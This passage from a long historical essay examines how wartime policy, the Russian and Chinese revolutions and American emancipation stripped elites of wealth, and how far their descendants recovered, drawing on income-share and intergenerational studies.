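| Top 0.1% | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Next 0.4% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Top 1% | 20% | 6.4% |

Richer groups lost more. The 4% of earners just below the top 1% kept about the same share as before.

Top incomes in Japan had been falling since 1938, which Moriguchi and Saez attribute mainly to wartime regulation, together with taxes and inflation. The war also destroyed a quarter of the country's physical assets, and air raids burned half of built-up Tokyo, where nearly half of the 5,000 top taxpayers lived, but the heavy raids came only in 1945.

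A 1938 law gave the military government sweeping control of the economy. Companies had typically paid dividends of more than 10% of their equity, but the government capped them at 8% in 1940 and at 5% by 1945. It controlled farm rents and land prices from 1939, and from 1941 it paid tenants more for their rice than it paid landlords for the rice they collected as rent. It also limited executives' bonuses, standardized wages and raised taxes six times between 1937 and 1945. Inflation reduced the real value of every fixed payment.

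This leveling happened without strong unions. The best-paid 1% of employees' share of all wages fell from 8.9% in 1935 to 3.2% in 1944, although the government had independent unions dissolved in 1940. The policies also had purposes other than equality. The rules on rice and rents, for example, were meant to get tenants to grow more food. The country's average income fell steeply toward the end of the war and did not pass its 1938 level again until 1959.

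After Japan surrendered, an American-led occupation governed through Japanese ministries until 1952. In November 1945, it ordered the government to tax war profits and stop paying wartime compensation, according to the National Diet Library's *Economic Reconstruction*. The occupation's land reform of 1947–50 then made landlords sell most of their farmland to their tenants, and the share of land that tenants farmed fell from 46% in 1941 to 9% in 1955. The transfers were legally sales, but consumer prices rose by 5,300% between 1944 and 1948, so a fixed sum lost more than 98% of its value. Inflation reduced what former tenants still owed by more than 80% in three years, a history by the University of Pittsburgh says, and the landlords' compensation became almost worthless.

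Rich families also paid a one-time tax on everything they owned. Rates ran from 25% on personal assets above 100,000 yen to 90% on the largest fortunes, according to the University of Pittsburgh. About 13% of households paid it and lost a third of their property on average. The 5,000 richest households lost more than 70%.

The breakup of the zaibatsu is more famous than the property tax but seems to have cost their owners less. The authorities took the families' shares and sold them to employees and other investors. According to a University of Pittsburgh account of the Mitsui family, company representatives persuaded the occupation authorities to pay the families in cash rather than in bonds they could not sell, and some families may have bought back shares after 1952. The truly confiscatory measure, according to the same account, was the property tax.

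These reforms barely affected the top income shares, which had already fallen by 1945, but they did reduce the wealth of the rich. Between 1936 and 1949, the average estate shrank by a factor of 140 among the top 0.01% of people who died, and by a factor of 18 in the lower half of the top 1%. Moriguchi and Saez argue that the reforms mattered mainly because they stopped the old pattern from returning. A law of 1947 ended the eldest son's right to inherit everything and required families to divide estates, whereas entail had kept the estates of rich Italian families whole before the plagues of the 1600s. Top estate tax rates exceeded 70%, and by 1949 more than half of all employees belonged to unions.

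The top 1% then received around 8% of income for the rest of the century, even as average incomes rose sixfold between 1955 and 1973. Postwar tax returns miss much interest and dividend income, so they may have hidden a recovery in the top 1%'s share. Moriguchi and Saez checked this for 1999 by assigning all such income in the country to the top 1%. This raised the group's estimated share from 7.8% to 10.6%, still far below its usual prewar level of about 16%.

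### Conscription and the case for taxing wealth

The best-known explanation of why governments taxed the rich so heavily comes from Scheve and Stasavage, who first set it out in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010). They argue that mass armies changed what voters thought was fair. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives, it could also force rich men, who were usually too old to fight and sometimes profited from the war, to give up their money. British politicians spoke of a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. Scheve and Stasavage classified the arguments about tax fairness in Parliament and found that such appeals to compensation rose from less than 6% of the total before the First World War to 62% during it.

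The evidence is weak for the obvious rival explanation, which is that poorer voters taxed the rich once they gained the vote. In 1900, countries where all men could vote had lower top income tax rates on average than other countries, and rates did not rise noticeably in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote. Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, found the same pattern in inheritance taxes over two centuries by comparing countries that did and did not extend the vote or mobilize for war.

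Hemel accepts that mass war raised taxes on the rich but doubts that fairness was the reason. If soldiers deserve compensation, everyone who stayed at home owes it, including shop workers. High taxes also lasted too long for fairness to explain them. The top American rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War, when many of the people paying it had fought in the Second World War. It then fell to 70% just as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam. Hemel suggests that bargaining power may explain the taxes better, because the state needed young men to fight, and most of them were not rich and could demand high taxes on the rich in return.

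Both explanations predict that the rich will pay more tax when the state needs a mass army, so tax rates alone cannot show which is right. Bargaining power better explains differences between countries, because the rich can bargain too. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that the rich resist wartime taxes more strongly because they expect to lose part of their wealth in the war. Using data on up to 18 countries, they conclude that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to block the increase.

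Japan fits the fairness argument poorly. Its military government conscripted millions of men and sharply reduced the incomes of the rich without having to win over a free electorate. It controlled dividends and rents because it needed to direct money and food toward the war. Fairness may explain tax votes in London or Washington, but governments could also level incomes as a by-product of running a war economy.

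### Sweden, Italy and Germany

In his more recent work, Piketty treats war as one part of a longer political history. In Conversations with Tyler's *Thomas Piketty on the Politics of Equality* (2022), he traces a movement toward equality from the French Revolution and the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, through progressive taxation, social security and the end of colonial rule. He calls Scheidel's view that inequality never falls without war or destruction relatively pessimistic, and he doubts that sources from before the late eighteenth century are good enough to support it. Speaking to ProMarket, he attributes the gains in equality to political mobilization, social struggles and revolution.

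Piketty counts the world wars as politics, so his account is hard to test against Scheidel's. But they disagree about whether peaceful politics could have produced similar leveling, and the best evidence on that comes from countries that stayed out of the fighting.

Sweden was neutral in both wars. Moriguchi and Saez note that the Second World War had a much smaller effect on top incomes there and in neutral Switzerland than in the countries that fought. Sweden still became very equal. Jesper Roine and Daniel Waldenström, who reconstructed its top incomes, found that by 1950 top earners already received a smaller share of income there than in other Western countries, and that most of the century's decline in their share came before the welfare state expanded. Social Democrats, supported by strong unions, had led nearly every government since 1932, so Sweden's experience favors Piketty's view.

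Scheidel can reply that war affected Sweden too. Sweden called up several hundred thousand men to guard its borders and raised taxes to pay for them, and Hemel reports that countries outside the Second World War also raised their top tax rates dramatically. But Switzerland called up a larger part of its population than Sweden did, and its top income shares changed little over the century. The threat of war therefore cannot explain why Sweden leveled so much more than Switzerland, and the difference probably comes from their domestic politics.

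Italy and Germany were the opposite case, with mass mobilization followed by rising inequality. Italy mobilized more than five million men for the First World War and Germany about thirteen million, so soldiers in both countries had a strong claim on the rich. In Italy, Mussolini's government abolished inheritance tax between close relatives in 1923, made strikes illegal in 1926 and then cut wages by decree, and inequality rose again. In Germany, the Nazis destroyed the unions in 1933 and held wages down while rearmament raised profits. By Dell's figures, the top 1% received about 11% of income in 1933 and about 16% in 1938, most of the way back to the level before the First World War.

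Mass mobilization therefore did not guarantee lasting leveling, even after enormous wartime sacrifice. The gains lasted where workers kept the power to defend them or, in Japan, where an occupying army had changed the rules of property. The same pattern appeared more slowly after 1945. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, another review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, summarizes their view that support for high taxes weakened as memories of the wars faded. But those memories faded in every country, and the results differed. Between the 1970s and 2005, the income share of the top 0.1% returned to its pre-Second World War level in the United States but stayed low in France and Japan.

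## The Russian revolution and its dispossessed classes

The world wars shrank the fortunes of rich families in Britain, France and Japan, but these families could still own businesses and leave property to their children. In Russia, the Bolsheviks (later the Communist Party) took power in November 1917 and abolished most large private property within a year. Theirs was the first communist revolution of the twentieth century, and communist revolutions make up most of what Scheidel calls transformative revolutions. In this section, "the elite" first means the nobles and big businessmen of the Russian Empire, and later the party officials who replaced them.

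### Land and wealth before 1917

Imperial law sorted people into hereditary groups called estates, each with its own rights. Peasants made up 77% of the population on the eve of the revolution, according to Stanford CDDRL's *The Surprising Persistence of Pre-Communist Social Structures in Russia*, a summary of a talk by the political scientist Tomila Lankina. About 10% were *meshchane*, townspeople who ranged from cobblers and market traders to teachers and doctors. Merchants and clergy were much smaller groups. The nobility numbered nearly two million, according to the historian Douglas Smith's *Former People*.

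Until 1861, nobles owned the serfs who worked their land. When the government freed the serfs, it made them compensate the landlords through yearly payments that were to last 49 years. Many landlords still sold their land, and by 1905 only about a third of noble households owned any. The others lived mainly on salaries and investments. Most peasants farmed a share of land that their village held in common.

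Russia had no income tax, so nobody knows exactly how much the rich received. *Social Tension in the Provinces of the Russian Empire* (Popov, Konchakov and Didenko) cites two estimates of the top 1%'s share of income around 1904–05, 15% and 18%. Both are lower than the shares in the United States and France at the time. Judging by income alone, the elite that was about to lose nearly everything had not been unusually rich, but income figures leave out that peasants also had fewer legal rights than other Russians.

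### How owners lost their property

Peasants began taking land months before the Bolsheviks came to power. The tsar abdicated in March 1917, and the police and courts that had protected landlords soon lost control of much of the countryside. PopMatters' *What Happened to Imperial Russia's Most Powerful Aristocratic Families?* recounts that looters plundered and burned thousands of estates that summer and autumn, and the owners fled or died. At Kotovka, in southern Russia, peasants and army deserters took Princess Vera Urusov's house apart board by board. Smith reports their explanation: "Because they sucked our blood." This first stage was a case of state collapse, since the landlords still had legal title to their fields but nobody would enforce it.

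The day after they seized power, the Bolsheviks issued a Decree on Land that ended private landownership without compensation and put the estates under the control of local peasant committees. They abolished the nobility as a legal class later in November 1917 and took over the private banks in December. In 1918 they repudiated the state's debts in February, banned all but very small inheritances in April, and nationalized large-scale industry in June and the more valuable city buildings in August.

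Few fortunes survived because these measures covered almost every kind of property. In Germany, by contrast, inflation ruined bondholders but left many factory owners better off. A rich Russian who sold his land in 1910 and sensibly spread the money across government bonds, bank deposits, company shares and an apartment building would have lost all four. Only property abroad and small valuables were out of reach of the decrees.

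In November 1918, agents of the Cheka, the Bolshevik political police, raided the Moscow house of Count Sergei Sheremetev, who was dying of gangrene. Smith writes that they took gold and silver worth around ten million rubles. One agent pulled the jeweled pins out of the countess's pincushion and told her, "This is how we take everything." The agents also arrested six men of the family. Two of them, both sons-in-law of the count, were shot dead in prison the following year.

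Enforcement was weaker in the countryside. The historian Matthew Rendle reports in *The Problems of 'Becoming Soviet'* that 11% to 12% of landowners still had a foothold on their former estates in the mid-1920s, some of them in the manor house. A campaign that began in 1925 expelled thousands, but up to 40% of these landowners held on until the end of the decade. So at most about one landowner in twenty kept even part of an estate for more than ten years.

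### The dead, the exiles and those who stayed

Nobody kept full records of the killing. Smith thinks the waves of terror between 1917 and 1941 probably killed tens of thousands of nobles, if not more. Out of nearly two million nobles, 20,000 deaths would be about 1% and 100,000 would be about 5%. Fighting, hunger and disease during the civil war of 1918–21 killed others. Unless the true number is far higher than Smith's, most nobles survived the terror and lost their position through confiscation and exile.

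During the Terror of the French Revolution, extraordinary courts condemned 1,158 nobles to death, less than 1% of the nobility. Napoleon began to bring the old nobles back into public life after 1799, and the return of the monarchy in 1814 completed their recovery. Russia had more deaths and no restoration, so families that survived the first years could not regain their old position by waiting.

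Most members of the great aristocratic families left the country during the civil war, according to The Moscow Times' *The Noble Survivors* (2017). The online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online estimates that 1 to 3 million former subjects of the empire were living abroad by 1921, but this includes Cossacks, merchants and peasants, so it is not a count of the nobles who left. The Golitsyns, one of the grandest families, had more than a dozen branches in 1917, and only one survived in Russia. Smith says more Golitsyns now live in North America than in Russia.

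Other nobles could not leave or did not want to. At Bogoroditsk, south of Moscow, 24 members of three related families gathered on one estate, where they pooled their rations and bartered with peasants for food. Several found work in schools and local government. They also put on plays and operettas for the town. Their host, Lev Bobrinskoi, died in a Bolshevik prison in 1922.

### The "former people"

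Nobles who stayed in Russia became "former people", a label that also covered the old empire's officials, officers, landowners and industrialists. The constitution of 1918 denied them the vote. The vote hardly mattered in a one-party state, but people without it were also more likely to lose jobs, housing, rations and places in higher education, and they paid higher taxes. Many took manual or office jobs to escape the category. In 1924 and 1926, the government extended the ban to people who had lived off hired labor or unearned income before the revolution. Between a quarter and half of all appeals succeeded, but Rendle finds that few nobles appealed. Nobles could hardly dispute their birth in the way that a shopkeeper could dispute having been a trader.

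Yet the new government could not run the country without educated people. In the 1920s, about 20% of its officials and technical staff came from the old regime. Around 35% of the leadership of the Commissariat of Agriculture, the ministry responsible for the land that nobles had lost, had noble backgrounds. Thousands of tsarist officers served in the new army. Smith argues that this dependence also made former people convenient scapegoats when the government failed to keep its promises.

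Their position worsened greatly from 1928, when the government purged specialists from ministries and industry. After an assassin killed the Leningrad party leader Sergei Kirov in December 1934, the city's authorities targeted more than 11,000 former people for arrest or exile. The heads of families included 1,434 nobles, 67 of them princes. By then, Prince V. D. Volkonskii worked at a milk plant and Count A. S. Lanskoi was an unskilled factory laborer. Their birth alone put them in danger, since they had lost their wealth long before.

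By the Great Terror of 1937–38, nobles were only one of many groups at risk. The victims included much of the Communist leadership and Yakov Peters, who had led the raid on Count Sheremetev's house.

### What collectivization cost the peasants

Peasants gained most of the landlords' fields in 1917–18, but they kept them for little more than a decade. From 1929, Stalin's government forced them into collective farms, which took over their land, draft animals and tools. Each farm had to sell the state a fixed quantity of grain at a very low price, and its members shared what remained. In 1930–31, the police deported about 1.8 million people as *kulaks*, supposedly rich peasants, although many owned little more than their neighbors.

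Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than give them up, and other animals starved along with their owners. By 1933 the country had lost about half its cattle and horses. The state kept taking grain after poor harvests, and the famine of 1932–33 killed roughly 5 to 8 million people, mostly in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and the grain regions of southern Russia. Survivors could not easily leave for the cities, because the government generally did not give collective farmers the internal passports it introduced in those years.

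Even by the lowest of these estimates, the famine killed more than twice as many people as belonged to the nobility in 1917. Lankina adds in *Response to Comments on Estate Origins of Democracy in Russia* that the peasants who died after deportation were often the most ambitious, whose children might have been the first in their families to go to university. The revolution took wealth from the rich, but the land it gave peasants was back under state control by the early 1930s.

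### Soviet incomes and official privileges

*From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017) estimates how Russian incomes were distributed from 1905 onward. For recent decades, it combines surveys, tax records and national accounts.

| Share of all income | 1905 | 1990–91 | 1996 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | about 18% | about 5% | about 16% | 20% |
| Top 10% | 45–50% | under 25% | over 45% | 46% |
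| Bottom half | | about 30% | under 10% | 17% |

The 1905 estimate of the top 1%'s share is the weakest because it relies on officials' forecasts of what an income tax would raise. In France, similar forecasts turned out to be too low once the tax existed. Other economists think the Russian figure is too high. But no plausible error is large enough to account for the share's fall to 4–5%, where it stood for much of the Soviet period.

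The share fell so far mainly because hardly anyone could still receive rent, dividends or profits. The government also narrowed differences in pay, but in some years Soviet earnings were still about as unequal as British ones. Incomes were most equal in the mid-1920s. They became less equal under Stalin, and by the mid-1950s the top 1% received close to 6% of income. Incomes then gradually became more equal until about 1980.

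Between 1905 and 1956, average real income in the bottom half of the population grew by 2.6% a year, nearly quadrupling. Average income in the top 1% fell by 0.3% a year. In the top 0.001% it fell by 3% a year, a total drop of almost four-fifths. These figures track income groups rather than families. The people at the very top in 1905 were mostly owners of land and businesses, but by 1956 they must have been people the state paid well. The 1956 figures also leave out everyone who had died in the famine, the terror and the wars.

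Money incomes also understate how well Soviet officials lived. The state fixed prices and many goods were scarce, so a shopper with plenty of rubles might find no decent meat to buy. Officials could use vacation facilities and special shops that stocked such goods. Novokmet and colleagues could not put a value on these privileges. They think the Soviet top 1% may have lived substantially better than its income of four or five times the average suggests, but probably not nearly as well as the tsarist top 1%.

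A rough calculation supports them. If the top 1% received 5% of money income and privileges doubled its members' earnings, their true share was about 9.5%. For that share to return to 18%, the privileges would have had to be worth more than three times their salaries. That may have been true of a few party leaders, but it is hard to believe that it was true of the whole top 1%.

An official also lost his privileges if he lost his post, and he could not sell them or leave them to his children. In this respect he was more like a Mycenaean wanax, whose income depended on running the palace, than like Count Sheremetev.

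### The educated families that kept their standing

A new elite had clearly replaced the old one at the top of Soviet politics, and many of the new leaders came from peasant and working-class families. Hanson (2024) notes in *Integrating Continuity and Change in the Study of Soviet Society* that Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev all rose partly by organizing or joining campaigns to exceed production targets.

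Lankina, in *The Estate Origins of Democracy in Russia*, argues that this was much less true lower down. In her account, the townspeople, merchants, clergy and nobles who had an education before 1917 became the core of the Soviet intelligentsia (people in professional and other nonmanual jobs). Their children and grandchildren became doctors, engineers, teachers and scholars.

Much of the evidence comes from Samara, a city on the Volga where Lankina's own family lived. Lankina used archives, letters and interviews with descendants to trace families and their social circles through the revolution. Stanford CDDRL describes three ways these people adapted. Some young people joined traveling campaigns to educate workers and peasants. Prominent nobles and merchants found shelter in museums, archives and libraries. Doctors and other professionals often stayed in their old jobs while the institutions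 around them became Soviet.

Lankina also used the 1897 census to compare regions. Where *meshchane* had made up a larger share of the population, the workforce under communism and afterward tended to be better educated and to include more professionals. In his review, *Democracy for the Democrats?*, the political scientist Egor Lazarev counts more than forty statistical tests in Lankina's book. The *meshchane* share is a significant predictor in every one, even after Lankina allows for the size of towns and of ethnic and religious minorities. Lazarev finds this puzzling because it is unclear what other regional differences the measure could reflect.

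The mechanism is plausible because the government could give a doctor's house to someone else in an afternoon but needed years to train another doctor. The nobles Rendle describes also lived on what they had learned, including languages, music and bookkeeping. Princess Meshcherskaia's mother became a cook at a waterworks in 1918, and the managers made her a supervisor when they discovered she could read and write. Lidiia Zemlianin, the daughter of a tsarist officer, applied to a Moscow institute in 1930 and was rejected. She worked as a seamstress for five years, then entered a university as a "worker" and studied geology. There she met her future husband, a noble who had got in by working as a coal miner.

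Lazarev's main objection is that family histories leave out the newcomers. A study of medical dynasties can show that some doctors' grandchildren became doctors, but not who the other doctors were. Lazarev would like to see the family origins of medical graduates in Samara in 1930, 1950, 1970 and 1990, and the same figures for a provincial French city such as Bordeaux. The revolution would still have opened up the profession a great deal if 60% of the Soviet graduates descended from the old educated estates and the figure in Bordeaux were 90%, even though 60% alone would look like remarkable persistence. Lazarev also points out that nobody can measure leveling across a whole society without studying the peasants and workers who made up most of it.

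Lankina accepts that the book has an urban bias but doubts that anyone could collect these figures. Under Stalin, people from privileged families could end up in a camp if officials discovered their origins, so many invented worker or peasant ancestors, and records would exaggerate the number of newcomers. Lankina adds that peasants were already gaining education before 1917, so some of their later progress might have happened without the revolution. Hanson replies that the change in the 1930s, when millions of peasants moved into new industrial cities, was still large enough to count as a social transformation.

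Lankina and Hanson could both be right. *Meshchane*, nobles and clergy together made up about 12% of the empire's population. Suppose their descendants took 40% of the places at a Soviet medical school in the 1930s. A young person from one of these families would have been about five times as likely to get in as anyone else, which fits Lankina's account. But newcomers would still have filled 60% of the places, which fits Hanson's. The evidence for persistence is good, but without real figures it does not show what share of such places went to newcomers.

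Lankina's evidence concerns professional standing, not large fortunes. The Sheremetevs' wealth was in land, houses and treasure, which the Bolsheviks took. A schoolteacher in Samara had much less to lose, and had knowledge the Soviet state still wanted. Skills did not protect people from arrest, as the purge of specialists showed, but a family could pass skills on without owning anything.

### The new rich after 1991

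Russia became extremely unequal again within about five years of the Soviet Union's fall. Prices rose nearly 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996. Pensions and low wages did not keep up, which is the main reason the bottom half's share of income fell by two-thirds. The government also privatized state companies very quickly, partly by giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares. Many people who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply, which let small groups of buyers build large holdings. Other buyers got valuable companies through favorable deals with the state. The top 1%'s share of income passed 26% in 2008 and has been around 20–22% since 2010.

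Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic also gave up communism, but the top 1% there receives only 10–14% of income. Novokmet and colleagues link the difference to the speed and chaos of Russian privatization and to the large amount of wealth Russians moved abroad. Foreigners also own many eastern European companies and so receive part of the region's capital income.

The old magnates' heirs did not get their property back. Russia never passed a general law returning land, factories or houses to the families who owned them before 1917, and the new fortunes came from Soviet assets such as oil fields and metal works. After about ninety years, Russia's top income share had returned to at least its tsarist level, but the fortunes belonged to different families. The new rich have kept much of their wealth in places like Switzerland and Cyprus. VoxEU reports that by 2015 rich Russians held about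 as much financial wealth offshore as the whole population held inside the country.

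## Chinese landlords and American slaveholders whose families recovered

Many educated Russian families seem to have kept their standing through the revolution, but nobody has the figures to show how large their lead was. Economists have better figures for two other elites, whose families they have followed for two generations after their losses. Chinese Communists took the landlords' land around 1950 and then treated their families as class enemies for almost thirty years. In the American South, the Civil War of 1861–65 ended with the freeing of about four million enslaved people, whose market value had made up about half of the region's wealth. In this section, "the elite" means landlords and rich peasants in China and slaveholders in the South, especially those who held the most people.

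### Land reform and class labels in China

Before the Communists came to power, landlords were about 4% of China's rural population and owned perhaps 40% of the farmland, though this varied greatly by region. Between 1946 and the early 1950s, party work teams went from village to village and gave every household a class label. Landlords lived mainly on rent, while rich peasants worked in their own fields but also hired laborers. Middle peasants, poor peasants and laborers ranked below them.

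The teams then held meetings at which villagers accused their landlords of past abuses. Under a national law of 1950, the state confiscated the landlords' fields, draft animals, tools and surplus grain, and left each landlord family a plot about the size of everyone else's. More than two-fifths of China's farmland changed hands. Collective farms had taken over most of that land from its new owners by the end of 1956.

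Crowds beat some landlords to death at these meetings, and tribunals sentenced others to be shot. Most estimates of the death toll range from 1 to 2 million. If landlord families had about 20 million members, that is 5% to 10% of them, probably a higher death rate than among Russian nobles.

The survivors' children inherited their parents' label, which hurt their applications for jobs, party membership and university. It could also get them killed during the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies in the party and society, which began in 1966. That August and September, militants in Daxing county, near Beijing, killed 325 people from families with bad labels and wiped out 22 households.

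The government also closed schools in 1966 and canceled the university entrance examination. Most schools reopened within a few years, but universities admitted few students until the early 1970s and then chose applicants by political recommendation. The government restored the examination in 1977, and the party dropped most class labels in 1979. A landlord's son born in 1950 could therefore inherit neither land nor a business, and had very little chance of a degree.

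### The landlords' grandchildren

*Persistence through Revolutions*, by Alesina, Seror and colleagues, uses the class labels to find the old elite's descendants. It combines newly digitized archives with census data and modern household surveys. Because people in China still know their family's label, the paper can compare the grandchildren of landlords and rich peasants with everyone else, even though the families had lost their property.

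The revolutions made people more equal in the short run. Among those who grew up under them, the old elite's children had no clear lead in income or schooling. But the elite's grandchildren earn 17% more than other people, or 16% in a later revision of the paper. In that revision, they also have about 11% more years of schooling.

A 17% lead is far smaller than the one landlords once had, but ordinary inheritance might have left a similar lead without any revolution. If a landlord earned three times the average income and each generation kept 40% of its parents' lead in log income, the grandchildren would earn 19% more than average. At 70%, which is close to the figure for the wealth of English families with rare surnames, they would earn 71% more. Without a similar country that had no revolution for comparison, the 17% lead cannot show how much the revolutions reduced persistence.

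Ordinary inheritance does not explain this pattern, however. With inheritance alone, a family's lead would shrink with each generation, so the parents should have been further ahead than the grandchildren. In China the parents had hardly any lead, so the grandchildren's advantage can't have come mainly from their parents' money.

### What slaveholders lost

About 21% of white Southern households owned slaves in 1860, and fewer than 0.5% owned more than 50. The federal government compensated slaveholders only in the District of Columbia. Unlike bombing, emancipation did not physically destroy anything. The freed people could still work, but their labor now belonged to them, and planters had to pay for it.

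In *The intergenerational effects of a large wealth shock* (2021), Ager, Boustan and Eriksson measured the losses family by family. Census takers in 1860 asked households about their wealth, and a separate list recorded slaveholders and the people they owned. They matched about 175,000 of the 422,000 slaveholders on that list to the census, then used names, ages and birthplaces to look for the same men in 1870, their sons in 1900 and their grandsons in 1940.

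The average wealth of the roughly 22,000 slaveholders whom Ager and colleagues could follow to 1870 fell by 74%. Real estate fell by 53%, and personal property, which had included enslaved people, by 88%. Wealth also became more equal among white Southerners. In their 2019 draft, Ager and colleagues calculate that a household at the 90th percentile had 14 times as much wealth as the median household in 1860 and 10 times as much in 1870. These ratios leave out Black Southerners, and Boustan said in Research Highlights Podcast's *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021) that including them would make the 1860 ratio more like 300 to 1.

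Nearly everyone in the South became poorer, so a slaveholder's losses do not by themselves show the effect of emancipation. Ager and colleagues compared men from the same state who had been equally rich in 1860 but had held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people. An enslaved person cost about $800 on average. Of two men worth $20,000, one might have owned one enslaved person and $19,200 of land and other property, while the other owned 18 enslaved people and only $5,600 of other property. Emancipation took far more from the second man.

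The table shows how far larger slaveholders and their descendants were ahead of or behind the families of equally rich men who had owned one enslaved person.

| People owned in 1860 | Owner's wealth, 1870 | Sons' estimated wealth, 1900 | Grandsons' estimated income, 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | −8% | +1% | +2% |
| 4–5 | −19% | 0% | +2% |
| 6–8 | −21% | −2% | +2% |
| 9–17 | −33% | −7% | +3% |
| 18 or more | −39% | −12% | −5% |

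Ager and colleagues conclude in their published abstract that the sons "almost entirely recovered" and the grandsons "completely converged". This describes most slaveholding families well, but is less accurate for the largest slaveholders, whose sons still had about a quarter of their fathers' gap, measured in logarithms. The 2019 draft cites studies in which 27% to 37% of a difference in wealth passes from father to son, so these sons recovered hardly faster than one would normally expect. The margin of error for their grandsons runs from about 16% behind to 7% ahead.

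The later figures are also less direct, because the census stopped asking about wealth after 1870 and the economists had to estimate each son's wealth from his occupation and where he lived. A farmer with 2,000 acres and a neighboring farmer with 50 would get the same estimate, which could hide both lasting losses and lasting advantages. Ager and colleagues tried this method on the fathers in 1870 and found a pattern similar to the one in the fathers' reported wealth. This is reassuring, but it does not prove that the method worked equally well thirty years later.

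Both groups had also fallen far behind the North. Ager and colleagues looked at Southerners in the richest 5% of households in 1860 whose surnames were not associated with large slaveholdings. By 1870 these Southerners had 68% less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. Their sons were 41% behind in 1900, and their grandsons' estimated incomes were 25% behind in 1940. The slaveholders' descendants therefore caught up with other white Southerners, but the Southern elite as a whole stayed behind its Northern counterpart for at least seventy years after the war.

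### What the families passed on

Alesina and colleagues first emphasized values in explaining the recovery of China's old elite. The elite's grandchildren are more individualistic, more favorable to markets and education, more likely to believe that hard work leads to success, and less opposed to inequality. Their families may have taught them these attitudes at home while schools and the state taught the opposite, and the attitudes would have become more useful once market reforms began in 1978. But doing well may instead have led the grandchildren to approve of markets and hard work.

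The revision gives more weight to knowledge and skills, and to family networks that survived the revolutions. Formal schooling cannot fully explain how advantage passed between the generations, because the middle generation had lost its lead in schooling. But a grandmother who could read might still have taught her grandchildren, and once the university entrance examination returned, those lessons could again help a well-prepared child get into university.

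The American researchers tried to rule out several explanations. In the 2019 draft, the sons of urban slaveholders also caught up, although their fathers had lost the most. This suggests that slaveholding families did not recover simply because they were better at business, since equally rich men in the cities who had fewer slaves were often merchants or manufacturers and presumably just as capable. Skill at managing plantation workers does not explain the recovery well either, because sons also recovered in counties that grew little cotton. Having fewer heirs, each with a larger share, is an unlikely explanation too, because slaveholding families did not have noticeably fewer children after the war.

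These tests are good evidence that slaveholders had no special talent that their equally rich neighbors lacked, but ability and education may still have helped slaveholders' sons recover. If a father's money mattered less than economists usually assume, a son could have caught up with his neighbors just by being as capable and well educated as they were.

Ager and colleagues think marriage and social connections are the most likely explanation. Before the war, planters had used enslaved people as collateral for loans, so emancipation also cut much of their access to credit. A father-in-law who had lost less could lend money or offer a job. Slaveholders' sons seem to have married into other slaveholding families, and into families that had lost less than their own. The historian Jonathan Bryant gives the example of Edward Copelan of Georgia, whose family lost its slaves and much of its wealth.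 Copelan left farming to work as a clerk and became a successful merchant.

But the statistical evidence on marriage is indirect. The 1900 census did not name a wife's father, so the economists used the average wealth of men who had daughters with the same first name, birthplace and approximate age. This shows that the wives had names common in slaveholding families, but not whom anyone married. The draft also cites conflicting studies of who owned the new industries. In one, more than 60% of North Carolina's textile mill owners came from prominent planter or farming families. In an older study of 254 Southern industrialists, about 80% had parents who owned no slaves. The other 20% or so came from slaveholding families, which made up about the same share of white households, so on this evidence they had no advantage in industry.

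Unlike Chinese landlords, most Southern planters also kept their land, although land prices fell by 60% in the main cotton states. Proposals to give freed families 40 acres each came to nothing, and according to *Black Americans' Landholdings and Economic Mobility after Emancipation*, only about 12% of Black households in its sample owned farmland in 1880. Southern legislatures tried to keep Black labor cheap by passing vagrancy laws and laws against hiring away another man's workers. The slaveholders' sons therefore grew up among landowners who still had political power. China is stronger evidence that families can pass on an advantage without property, because the state had taken the landlords' land and kept their children out of good positions.

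Emancipation also left freed families with almost nothing to pass on. *Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues, 2024) traces the gap between Black and white Americans' wealth from 1860 to 2020. White Americans still have about six times as much wealth per person.

### Families missing from the records

A household survey in modern China can include only descendants of people who survived, had children and stayed. It leaves out the households killed in Daxing and the landlords who fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong. The richest families had the best chance of escaping, so the old elite who stayed were probably poorer than the elite as a whole. Their descendants may also do less well than the descendants of those who left.

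Deaths could bias the results the other way. Suppose 10 out of 100 landlord families died out and the descendants of the other 90 earn 17% more than average. If the lost families count as earning zero, the average lead over all 100 is only 5%. This correction is too large, because ordinary families died out too, especially in the famine of 1959–61. Still, the survivors' success is weak evidence of how dangerous it was to be a landlord.

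The labels are another source of error. Work teams sometimes labeled a fairly ordinary farmer a landlord because the village was supposed to have one. Counting these families as elite would make the measured lead smaller than the true one.

The American study also has gaps, because it includes only men who survived the war and whose names were distinctive enough to find again, about one in five in the 2019 draft. Ager and colleagues adjusted their sample to resemble the men they could not find, and the results were similar when they left out the men most likely to have fought. But they could not adjust for differences that the census did not record. A ruined slaveholder who moved to Brazil or changed his name would be missing, and so would most daughters, because women usually took their husbands' surnames.

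### Taking wealth and ending an advantage

Boustan told the Research Highlights Podcast that one would have to be "really heroic" to apply the Southern results to modern fortunes, but she offered an example. If Silicon Valley lost half its wealth, its families would still know one another through marriages, schools and universities. Those who had lost the most could turn to friends who had lost less. This would help only if part of the network escaped the worst of the shock, as some slaveholders' in-laws seem to have done.

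The Chinese and Southern cases show that taking a family's wealth does not necessarily end its advantage permanently. Slavery was never restored, and the Chinese landlords never got their estates back. Yet by 1940 most slaveholders' grandsons were doing about as well as the grandsons of other white Southerners who had been equally rich. The Chinese government attacked schooling and family status as well as property, and the old elite's lead disappeared for one generation. It returned in the next, after the government had stopped holding these families back.

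## What decided whether elites fell

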